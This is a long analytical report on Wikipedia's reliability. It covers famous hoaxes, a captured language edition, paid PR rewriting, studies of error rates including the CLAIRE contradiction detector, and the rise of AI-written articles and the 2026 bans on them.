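A positive number means the attention came first. For 75 of the 83 hoaxes, the number was higher than the average for real articles created on the same day. The average difference was 0.123. If traffic around real articles stayed level, that would mean about 128 views before the hoax for every 100 after it.

Elebiary and Ciampaglia give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1227 to 0.1234, which is too narrow to be right for 83 hoaxes that differed so much from one another. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because chance would very rarely produce 75 out of 83. The cause is less clear. News about a subject might give people the idea for a hoax, or hoaxers might choose popular subjects because they want readers. The public list includes only hoaxes that lasted over a month or that the press covered, so the pattern may not hold for the thousands that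 reviewers catch within an hour.

### Three long-lived hoaxes

In July 2007, a user created a 4,500-word Wikipedia article about the Bicholim conflict, a fictitious war between the Portuguese in Goa and the Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. Morris's *After a half-decade, massive Wikipedia hoax finally exposed* recounts that within three months it had become a "good article", a quality label that fewer than 1% of English articles had. The user then applied for the higher "featured" status. Reviewers rejected the article for relying on a few weak sources, but did not notice that those sources didn't exist.

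The quality label and the references to printed books, which few people would try to find, probably helped the article survive. According to Now I Know's *The Bicholim Conflict*, one user pointed out in August 2011 that the Maratha leader would have been about ten years old at the time of the war, but nobody acted on it.

An editor called ShelfSkewed exposed the hoax in December 2012 while correcting invalid ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The ones in this article were invalid because the books did not exist. One of the main sources, supposedly from Oxford University Press, appeared neither on the publisher's website nor in WorldCat, a catalogue covering thousands of libraries. Six other editors agreed to delete the article. By then at least two other reference sites had copied it, and a bookseller was offering it in print for $20. A web crawler could have collected the online copies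 long after the article had disappeared from Wikipedia's own snapshots.

The hoaxes by a Chinese Wikipedia editor known as Zhemao were far larger. From 2010 she wrote several million words of invented history, mostly about Russia, and created 206 articles, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. One described a fictional silver mine with 30,000 slaves at Kashin, a real town, and had Moscow and the principality of Tver, which were real rivals, fighting over it for generations.

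Zhemao claimed to have a degree in Russian history and used at least four other accounts to support her own work. Her articles cited obscure sources that few Chinese readers could check. They also linked to one another, so a reader who doubted one article could find another that seemed to confirm it. Editors trusted her enough to give her an award. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, was translated into English, Arabic and Russian.

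Yifan, a novelist looking for ideas, uncovered Zhemao's hoax in 2022. The Russian articles on the same events were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, and a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Zhemao apologised and said she was a housewife with a high-school education who had kept inventing material to fill the gaps in her earlier inventions. Editors deleted most of the articles within weeks but warned that some false material might remain and some might have spread to other sites.

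A hoax can last with much less work than this. Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal god, had a two-sentence article with no sources from May 2005 until March 2015. The article predated new-page patrol, which began in 2007, and was so short that readers had almost nothing to question. Kumar and colleagues note that at least one nonfiction book went on to list him as a real god. An editor who later looked for a source could have cited that book, even though the article had misled the book's author.

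### Hoaxes that nobody has found

These studies include only hoaxes that somebody caught, which affects nearly all their numbers. The count of 21,218 hoaxes is a minimum, and the survival times are probably too short, because the longest-lasting hoaxes are the most likely to have been still undetected when the researchers collected their data. For example, a hoax created a year before the data ended could not be recorded as lasting two years.

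A small number of undetected hoaxes could considerably raise the estimated share that last more than a year. About 1% of known hoaxes, or 212, lasted that long. If another 1,000 had gone unnoticed for over a year, the share would be 1,212 out of 22,218, or 5.5%. Nobody knows how many hoaxes remain undetected.

Kumar and colleagues' program learned the signs of a hoax from hoaxes that people had managed to recognise, so it will be best at finding others like them. An experienced editor who invents a minor medieval bishop, cites a real but rare book and waits a year between edits would show few of these signs. It is harder to predict how widely undetected hoaxes are read. They have had more time to collect views, but the longest-lived known hoaxes tended to have fewer views per day.

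Checking articles at random would avoid this bias, but it would take a lot of work. If editors traced every source in 1,000 random articles and found no hoaxes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 21,000 hoaxes in an encyclopedia of seven million articles.

### A captured edition and a dispute over the Holocaust

Unlike a lone hoaxer, who has to avoid other editors' attention, an organised group can sometimes outvote them or drive them away. The clearest case is Croatian Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded in *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (2021) that a group of administrators and editors had effectively controlled that edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and deliberately slanted it towards Croatian nationalism. For example, they played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

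The problem was public knowledge for most of that time. In 2013, Croatia's education minister advised students to use other sources, including English Wikipedia. But each language edition largely governs itself, and the users who could block others for breaking the rules were part of the group breaking them. Volunteers from Wikimedia's other projects banned one of the leading administrators in 2020.

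Google released multilingual BERT in 2018, while the group still controlled Croatian Wikipedia, and trained the model on that edition among others. Text from a captured edition therefore reached a widely used model, although this doesn't show that the text changed the model's behavior.

The dispute over the history of the Holocaust in Poland is less settled. The historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) argued in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* that a small group of editors had skewed English Wikipedia's coverage for years. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 pages where editors discuss their work. In their account, the articles exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, understated Polish antisemitism and shifted some of the blame onto Jews.

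The editors they criticised rejected this, saying that the historians had made factual errors, mistaken ordinary disagreements for a coordinated campaign, and relied too much on the account of an editor banned from Wikipedia. These replies mostly concern the editors' motives and conduct. An article can be slanted even if nobody coordinated it, and a banned editor can still be right about a source, so each disputed passage has to be checked against the historical evidence.

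Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, took up the dispute in 2023 and barred some editors from the subject. Because the committee rules on editors' behavior and not on historical facts, a developer can't use its ruling to determine which versions of the articles were accurate.

For about 15 years, English Wikipedia carried the false claim that the Germans had killed some 200,000 people, mainly Poles, at a Warsaw death camp with gas chambers. *The Fake Nazi Death Camp*, a 2019 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, traced the claim's history on Wikipedia. Warsaw did have a concentration camp, but the claim of mass gassings came from a discredited theory that had appeared in print. Because editors could cite a real publication, checking that the source existed would not have exposed the error.

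### Paid rewriting

Companies and governments also pay people to make the articles about them more favourable. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation by Claire Wilmot alleging that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had outsourced Wikipedia edits for its clients. The edits date from 2016 to 2024, and a contractor called Web3 Consulting made many of the edits up to 2021, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*.

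According to Air Mail's summary, the alleged edits for Qatar made critical reporting less prominent before the 2022 World Cup and obscured references to a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Other alleged edits favoured one side in Libya's divided government. Editors also removed criticism and independent evaluations of performance from the page about AGRA, an agricultural programme in Africa backed by the Gates Foundation.

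The investigation identified 26 sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people. Wikipedia eventually banned them on suspicion of paid editing, and editors reversed the changes to the AGRA page after the violations came to light, according to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. The Jerusalem Post adds that secret paid editing also breaks the British public relations industry's code of conduct. Tim Allan, who founded Portland, later became the prime minister's communications chief and resigned in February 2026. There is no suggestion that he ordered the edits or knew of them.

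This kind of editing is difficult to catch because it doesn't have to add anything false. If someone deletes a negative evaluation, every remaining sentence may be accurate and well sourced, leaving a fact-checker nothing to correct. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), argues that small edits are effective because people hardly notice them, and that their effects are hard to reverse once the information has spread.

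The Wikipedia snapshot in Dolma 3 dates from the period of the alleged edits, so it may preserve some of the polished versions. Comparing it with the articles' edit histories would show which changes it contains.

### Pressure on Wikipedia in 2026

Wikipedia's influence on chatbots gives people another reason to fight over its articles. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that this influence has energised the site's critics. Elon Musk, Republican lawmakers and Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger accuse the site of left-wing bias. The Trump administration has also attacked it, as several authoritarian governments had before.

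Wikipedians also disagree among themselves. In November 2025, the other co-founder, Jimmy Wales, criticised the article "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. He wanted it to say that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions that way or rejected the description. Many editors were angry, partly because they had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence. Wales has no special authority over articles, and one editor told him to "show your homework".

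Editors can settle whether the Kashin silver mine existed by looking for it. The argument over Gaza is about how much weight to give different authorities and when Wikipedia should state a conclusion as fact. Each side's wording can cite real publications, so a developer who checked only that the sources existed and supported the text would have no reason to prefer either version.

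## How often encyclopedias are wrong

Most errors in Wikipedia are probably honest mistakes, unlike the hoaxes and paid edits in the previous section. For example, an editor might misread a date, or update a population figure in one article but forget to update it in another. Published error rates range from under 0.3% to 90%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### Nature's comparison with Britannica

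In December 2005, the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a news article by Jim Giles comparing Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The journal's reporters chose 50 scientific subjects and sent the two encyclopedias' entries on each to an expert, without saying which was which. They asked the experts to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and received 42 usable reviews.

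The experts found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or averages of 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Only eight errors, four in each encyclopedia, were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept.

A historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on Dmitry Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table, and 8 in Britannica's. Without that pair of articles, Wikipedia would have had 24% more errors than Britannica instead of 32% more.

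Nature summarized Wikipedia as "com[ing] close" to Britannica, while Britannica considered a third more errors a large difference. In *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr (2006) objected that the survey covered only science, where Wikipedia tends to be strongest. The reporters had also dropped some of the experts' complaints, including those about bad phrasing that didn't seriously hinder understanding. Carr had no expertise in the subjects, but thought Wikipedia's errors looked more substantial than Britannica's.

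### What Britannica disputed

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that *Nature* retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. It objected that some of the entries reviewed did not come from the main encyclopedia. The one on Dolly the sheep came from a yearbook, and the one on ethanol from an edition for students. The expert on lipids complained of missing topics after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. For the aldol reaction, the reporters had joined passages from two articles.

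In a longer reply, Nature said it had compared what visitors would find on the two websites. It accepted that the combined text on the aldol reaction might have confused the expert, but noted that two of the four errors in it were plain errors of fact.

Britannica also complained that nobody had checked the experts' claims. One expert had marked the Italian town's name "Crotone" as a misspelling, although it is the standard modern spelling. Another wanted the article on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, to include the chemical equation. Britannica's editors thought a description in words was enough for general readers. A chemistry student might well disagree, so whether the missing equation counts as an error depends on who the article is for.

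Even a simple number could be hard to judge. Britannica had called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, and the expert replied that he was the 13th surviving child of 17. Wikipedia had apparently made him the 14th, which also counted as an error. Britannica said in its defense that scholars disagree about whether he was the 13th or 14th surviving child. If they do, that supports Wikipedia's figure more than Britannica's.

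Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It admitted that it had not checked the experts' claims, but argued that their mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the experts did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from. This argument supports the comparison well, though some experts may have guessed, since several found the Wikipedia entry confusing and badly organised. It does not support the totals, because if a quarter of the complaints about each encyclopedia were mistaken, both counts would be a third too high and the ratio between them would stay the same.

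Britannica contested fewer than half of the 123 errors, so more than 60 would remain even if all its objections were correct. Comparing that reduced number with Wikipedia's 162 would be unfair, because nobody had tried as hard to dismiss the errors on Wikipedia's list.

### Missing information and false statements

In later reviews of medical articles, the error rate depends heavily on whether omissions count as errors. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. The factual error rate was below 0.3%, and the articles covered more than 93% of the information that medical students need. Results for the English articles were similar.

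*Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* (2011) describes a test in which researchers looked up a fixed set of questions about drugs. They found answers to 82.5% of them in Medscape, a reference site for doctors, but only 40% in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's articles contained few factual errors but often left out doses and interactions. Its guidelines discourage listing doses, partly because someone could change a number and seriously harm a reader.

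*Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (2020), a review of many studies of Wikipedia's health content, found that their conclusions varied between medical fields. One study judged Wikipedia accurate but incomplete as a surgical reference, while another considered it unsuitable as a drug reference for professionals. For training data, false statements probably matter more than gaps, because a model can learn a missing dose from another source.

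### Errors per article and errors per statement

Surveys that count articles with at least one error give much higher figures. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) describes a test in which the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung examined over 1,000 random articles from German Wikipedia and found problems in more than a third. heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information* puts the share with outdated or incorrect information at about 40%. An old population figure counts as a problem in this test even if it was correct when added.

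Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, reports an even higher rate. Every day for a month, Bayer asked ChatGPT to find an error in that day's "featured" article ("featured" is the highest quality grade on English Wikipedia). ChatGPT found at least one valid error in 28 of 31 articles. Bayer alone judged whether the errors were valid, and accepted 38 of the 56 that ChatGPT alleged.

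These figures are compatible with a low error rate per statement. If each of an article's *n* statements independently has probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that the article contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per statement | Article with 50 statements | Article with 500 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 14% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |

Long articles can therefore do badly on this measure even when they are more accurate than short ones. Featured articles tend to be long.

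### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

Experts can't review an encyclopedia of seven million articles. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) instead looked for claims in English Wikipedia that contradict each other. If two articles give different opening years for the same bridge, at least one of them must be wrong, and a program can detect the contradiction without any outside information about the bridge.

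The CLAIRE system works on a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2024. A language model first splits the text into short statements that make sense on their own, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936". For each statement, the model searches the other articles for up to ten steps, using what it finds to choose the next search. It can also request an explanation of a technical term or a summary of the differences between people with similar names. It then compares the statement with the evidence and gives it a score from 0 (consistent) to 1 (contradicted). A person reads the evidence and decides whether the statement is contradicted.

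The statement about the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa came from the article on Oscar Niemeyer. Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. To find this contradiction, the system had to subtract one year from another and confirm that both articles referred to the same Costa.

### From 700 facts to 3.3%

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 really did contradict something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence is:

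2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) = 0.017

The true rate of contradicted facts on Wikipedia is likely to be between 1.6% and 5.0%. Wikipedia contains an estimated total of about 2.4 billion facts, so between 37.6 million and 121.9 million of them are likely to be contradicted. The headline of Bayer's review, *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (2025), uses the middle of this range, so its "at least" is too strong.

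The 3.3% excludes any contradictions that CLAIRE missed, because people checked only the 44 facts it flagged. Its published scores on a separate test set imply that it caught about 86% of the contradictions there. At that rate, the true figure for Wikipedia would be about 3.8%. But the 86% is likely too high, because the people who labelled the test set relied on evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, and they would probably have marked a fact as consistent if its searches had missed the contradiction.

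However, the share of facts that are false could be lower or higher than 3.3%. If one article says the bridge opened in 1931 and another says 1913, both statements count as contradicted, but one of them may be right. If every contradiction were a pair with one correct statement, only about 1.6% of Wikipedia's facts would be both contradicted and false. But the method cannot detect a wrong year that appears in only one article, or one that several articles copied from the same mistaken book. Nobody knows how many such errors there are.

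A contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, though sometimes there is a clue. The French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth, so an editor may have copied the wrong date. A dataset published in 2021 includes this error, and Bayer found it still uncorrected in December 2025. In other cases, someone has to check the original sources.

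### What the contradictions are about

To study what kinds of contradiction occur, Semnani and colleagues collected 331 confirmed examples from Wikipedia's "vital articles", a set of about 50,000 that volunteers consider especially important. They picked facts that were likely to be contradicted, so the shares below are only a rough guide to Wikipedia as a whole.

| Kind of contradiction | Share |
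|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Direct or implied logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Numbers account for 54.7% of the contradictions. Many of the numbers that differ by one unit are years or other dates, where a reader would hardly notice the error.

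Whether two articles contradict each other sometimes depends on how strict the judge is. One article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, and another to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. Semnani and colleagues counted this as a contradiction, although a third article says it could be either century. They did not count a case where two articles converted a five-cent subway fare from 1904 into $2 and $1.70 in 2023 money, because the higher figure might have been rounded.

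Rates by subject range from 17.7% for history to 5.6% for mathematics. All are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%, partly because they include every fact that the CLAIRE system flagged as potentially contradicted, before anyone had confirmed the contradictions. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the 700 random facts. Every subject except mathematics has a rate of at least 9.4%, so mathematics would have to supply more than 80% of the facts to bring the average down to 6.3%. The subject rates may come from a looser standard or leave out many of the facts.

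The ranking is more plausible than the rates. Semnani and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is more precise about technical subjects. Another possible reason is that many articles mention the same battle or king, so there are more chances for them to contradict each other. A theorem may appear in only one article, so an error in it wouldn't create a contradiction.

### Benchmarks that inherit the errors

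Benchmarks that take their answers from Wikipedia can penalise a model for a correct answer. Semnani and colleagues checked two of these benchmarks for contradictions. One was FEVEROUS, in which a system has to label claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. They found that other passages in Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims the benchmark labels as supported.

Wikipedia contains a conflicting answer for 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set designed so that each question has only one answer. Conflicts on this scale make small differences between high-scoring systems hard to interpret.

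Both rates are less certain than they appear. Semnani and colleagues give margins of error of 0.5 points for FEVEROUS and 1.1 for AmbigQA, but samples of 700 would give margins of about 2.5 and 1.9. Much larger samples would explain the difference, but it would then be unclear whether people checked every flag by hand, as they did for the 44 from Wikipedia, nearly half of which were false alarms.

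Wikipedia's editors have marked some contradictions. Bayer's review quotes a 2024 study that found about 1,200 articles with a warning label for inconsistent content. The people who turn Wikipedia into training data typically remove these labels and keep the text, so a model learns from the disputed passage without the warning human readers see.

### A trial with eight editors

Semnani and colleagues also built CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights suspicious statements, and tested it with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions with the extension, and seven of the eight felt more confident about finding them.

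This result is promising, but the test was small and favourable to the tool. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, and they don't report checking the contradictions that the editors listed. One editor was impressed to see 126 alleged contradictions within a few minutes, while another was annoyed every time the tool was wrong. For example, the tool treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, so in a list of American buildings with Palladian influence, it flagged every building whose own article gave a different style.

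CLAIRE is not accurate enough to correct Wikipedia on its own. Given a contradicted fact and a consistent one from the test set, it would score the contradicted one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Checking every fact that CLAIRE would flag across the whole encyclopedia would take about 16 million hours. At the rate in the random sample, it would flag about 150 million facts, and the paid workers who helped label the test set took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but editors would still need to find a reliable source to settle each real contradiction.

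## AI-written articles and unreliable sources in Wikipedia

Someone with a chatbot can add several thousand fluent, footnoted words to Wikipedia in an afternoon without opening a source. Volunteers on the English edition banned most AI-written text in March 2026, but plenty of it was already in the encyclopedia. Many Wikipedia footnotes also link to news sites whose articles are largely AI-generated.

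### How much new text is AI-written

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* by running two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. At that setting, GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%), and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%).

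Subtracting 1% for false alarms gives 4.36% for GPTZero. The actual false-alarm rate may have been slightly higher, since one detector flagged 39 of the old articles, or 1.3%. The number of AI-written articles the detectors missed is a bigger uncertainty. Brooks and colleagues did not try to measure it, so they treat their figure as a minimum. The rates for German, French and Italian were lower, but the detectors probably miss more AI text in those languages.

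Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles. If their flags had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about five, and they didn't overlap on any of the old articles. These 45 articles are therefore very likely to be AI-written.

The researchers checked the histories of these 45 articles and found that eight promoted a business, website or other organisation. One described a British estate that was for sale and cited a page labelled "fictional". Another eight pushed a political view. One user changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and created a new article about it within the hour. Some articles had good sources and seemed to come from people who knew a subject, such as snakes or fungi, and used AI to help them write. The English articles that either detector flagged had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for new articles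 in general.

Later estimates, published in an IEEE Spectrum interview in October 2026, are much higher. About 20% of new articles and drafts were AI-written at the end of 2025, and 15–16% in early 2026. These estimates come from work with WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023. They can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2024 because they include drafts that may never become articles. The drop in early 2026 may have come too soon to be an effect of the March ban. All these figures are shares of new pages, and most of English Wikipedia's seven million articles are older than ChatGPT.

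### Real sources that don't support the text

The best evidence on the quality of AI-written Wikipedia text comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In 2025, it ran the detector Pangram on all 3,078 new articles that its participants had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), all written after ChatGPT's release. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that about half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

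Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, a well-known fault of chatbots that the staff had expected to find. More than two thirds cited real sources on the right subject, but the sources did not contain the information in the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a footnote had this problem.

A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented reference. Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1931 and cites page 112 of a real county history. An editor can confirm in a library catalogue that the book exists, and its title fits the subject. Only someone who finds the book and checks page 112 will discover that the page is about a canal. The citation would also have none of the invalid book numbers that exposed the Bicholim hoax.

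林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited real but off-topic German and French publications. The French one was about a different organism. An English-speaking editor would have had to read both publications to discover that they were off topic.

A sentence that fails this check isn't necessarily false. The bridge may have opened in 1931, and the chatbot may have attached the wrong book to a correct date. Wiki Education points out that a reader can't know. It did not report checking a sample of unflagged articles in the same way, so its figures don't show how much worse the AI-written articles were. Students who write their own text also misquote sources, though probably few would get nearly every footnote wrong.

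Newer models still have this problem, according to a September 2026 panel summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found such a failure in every piece of flagged student work. These are impressions from people who work with such text, and nobody on the panel gave an error rate for the newer models.

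In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking its participants' edits almost as soon as they made them and emailing people whose text was flagged by Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram generated 1,406 alerts, 314 of them for live articles. Only 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, while the organisation had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the warnings. Pangram also wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose.

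Cleaning up the articles took far more time than the participants had probably spent on them. Staff cut some articles down to a few sentences, moved others out of the encyclopedia and proposed deleting the worst. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even though the staff considered those articles entirely invented.

### Translations that add errors

Even when a language model only translates a Wikipedia article, it can change the facts and references in the original. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports on the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of chatbots. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with translators expected to produce 5 to 20 articles a week. OKA had published more than 1,500 articles.

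Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of AI Cleanup, checked the first few translations on a list and found errors in several. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family. An article about the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. In other articles, the translation had swapped one source for another or added sentences with no source. Lebleu didn't choose the articles because they looked bad, but the check was too small to give an error rate.

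Editors agreed to block any OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support and then adds more such text, but they did not ban OKA's translations. Other editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepted that errors occur but said that translators are paid by the hour, have no fixed quota and must check their text against the sources. OKA has since told them to use a second language model to check each draft for differences from the original. This should catch an added paragraph, but not a bad reference that was already in the original article.

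Machine translation can do more damage in small Wikipedia editions, where few people can check it. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. The administrator of the Greenlandic edition found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its articles, and eventually asked for the edition to be closed.

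These editions differ from others that grew through older automation. Brooks and colleagues note that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of automatically created pages. One program, Lsjbot, had made a million short articles in various languages by 2013. Such programs put information from a database into ready-made sentences, so they repeat the database's mistakes but do not invent events. A language model that handles Greenlandic poorly can produce text that isn't really Greenlandic, and future translation systems may then learn from it.

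Brooks and colleagues raise the possibility that translations also carry AI-written claims from one Wikipedia edition to another, but they do not document a case. They found an Italian contributor who had translated 57 articles from French Wikipedia. Binoculars flagged all of them and GPTZero flagged none, so a flag may sometimes mean only that a machine translated human-written text.

### What the English edition bans

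In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rule did not cover AI text added to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a stricter one after several earlier attempts, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age gives the vote as 40 to 2, so only a tiny share of the edition's volunteers took part.

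Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after reviewing each one, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions. The guidance on LLM-assisted translation requires editors to keep the raw output outside the encyclopedia and label it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

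Enforcement depends on volunteers. The AI Cleanup project advises them to start from a suspicious sentence, check whether its source supports it, and look at the same editor's other recent additions. They can use a public noticeboard to report text that needs more work than one person can do. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a rule that, since August 2025, has also let administrators delete some AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion. To qualify, a Wikipedia article must show clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a chatbot's greeting to the user left in the text. 林 explains that a high score from an AI detector is not enough.

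Wikipedia's software gives limited help in detecting AI-generated material. Since December 2025, a filter has marked edits that look AI-written, and since September 2026, a second has checked for references that seem to come from a chatbot. That month, the English edition also began warning people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. People who retype the text or remove the traces first will not see the warning.

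### Arguments for and against the ban

The main argument for the ban is that chatbots produce text much faster than volunteers can check it against its sources. Reports about AI use were also taking up more and more of administrators' time. Programs that act on their own make this worse. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March 2026. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

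Some supporters also value human writing for its own sake. Lebleu hopes to preserve a "purely human-written corpus" (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026), which would also benefit AI developers who want recent text by people. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales has a more practical reason, which is that models invent information. He accepts that newer models do this less but still calls the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

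Opponents argue that a ban punishes careful users along with careless ones. Some of the flagged articles that Brooks and colleagues examined were well organised and well sourced. Wiki Education encourages people to use chatbots to find sources and gaps in articles. Students in seven of its classes described the tools as helpful in 87% of 102 responses about such uses. The English guideline allows this kind of research but stops editors from publishing a chatbot's draft, even after checking every sentence. The loss is probably small, because Wiki Education's staff found that checking a draft properly takes longer than writing the article themselves.

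Wrongful accusations are a more serious objection. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being falsely accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor complained to the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation without result. This is one person's side of an unresolved dispute, but some such cases are bound to occur. If 150 of every 1,000 new articles are AI-written, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly flag eight or nine of the other 850. The guideline is meant to protect these authors. It states that writing style alone does not justify sanctions, and that editors must also consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules and what else the person has written.

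German Wikipedia adopted a stricter ban in February 2026, by 208 votes to 108. It covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The ban will miss well-disguised text, and critics there called it largely unenforceable because detectors are unreliable. But much AI text comes from well-meaning newcomers, who may stop once they learn the rule. Some of Wiki Education's participants removed their own text after a warning.

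### AI-generated news sites in the footnotes

A Wikipedia article written entirely by a person can still rely on AI text if it cites a website that a chatbot largely wrote. The French technology news site Next has been keeping a list of French-language news sites of this kind, which grew from 1,000 in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a summary of Next's report.

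Next's journalists judge the sites by eye, without relying on a detector's score. They also offer a free browser extension that warns readers when they open a listed site and lets them report others. Readers have sent in more than 5,000 reports this way. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) describes an earlier test of the journalists' method. In 2025, Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list of just over 800 sites cited in articles, and the volunteers' checks found none listed by mistake.

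If the volunteers checked all 800, the true error rate is probably below 0.4%, or at most about 75 mistakes in a list of 20,000. But the list has grown so quickly that newer entries may be less reliable, and AI text is harder to recognise by eye as models improve. The list also records how a site produces its articles, not whether they are true. A listed site may give the right score for a football match, often because it copied the score from a real newspaper. Its articles are still risky to rely on because probably nobody reviewed them before they went online.

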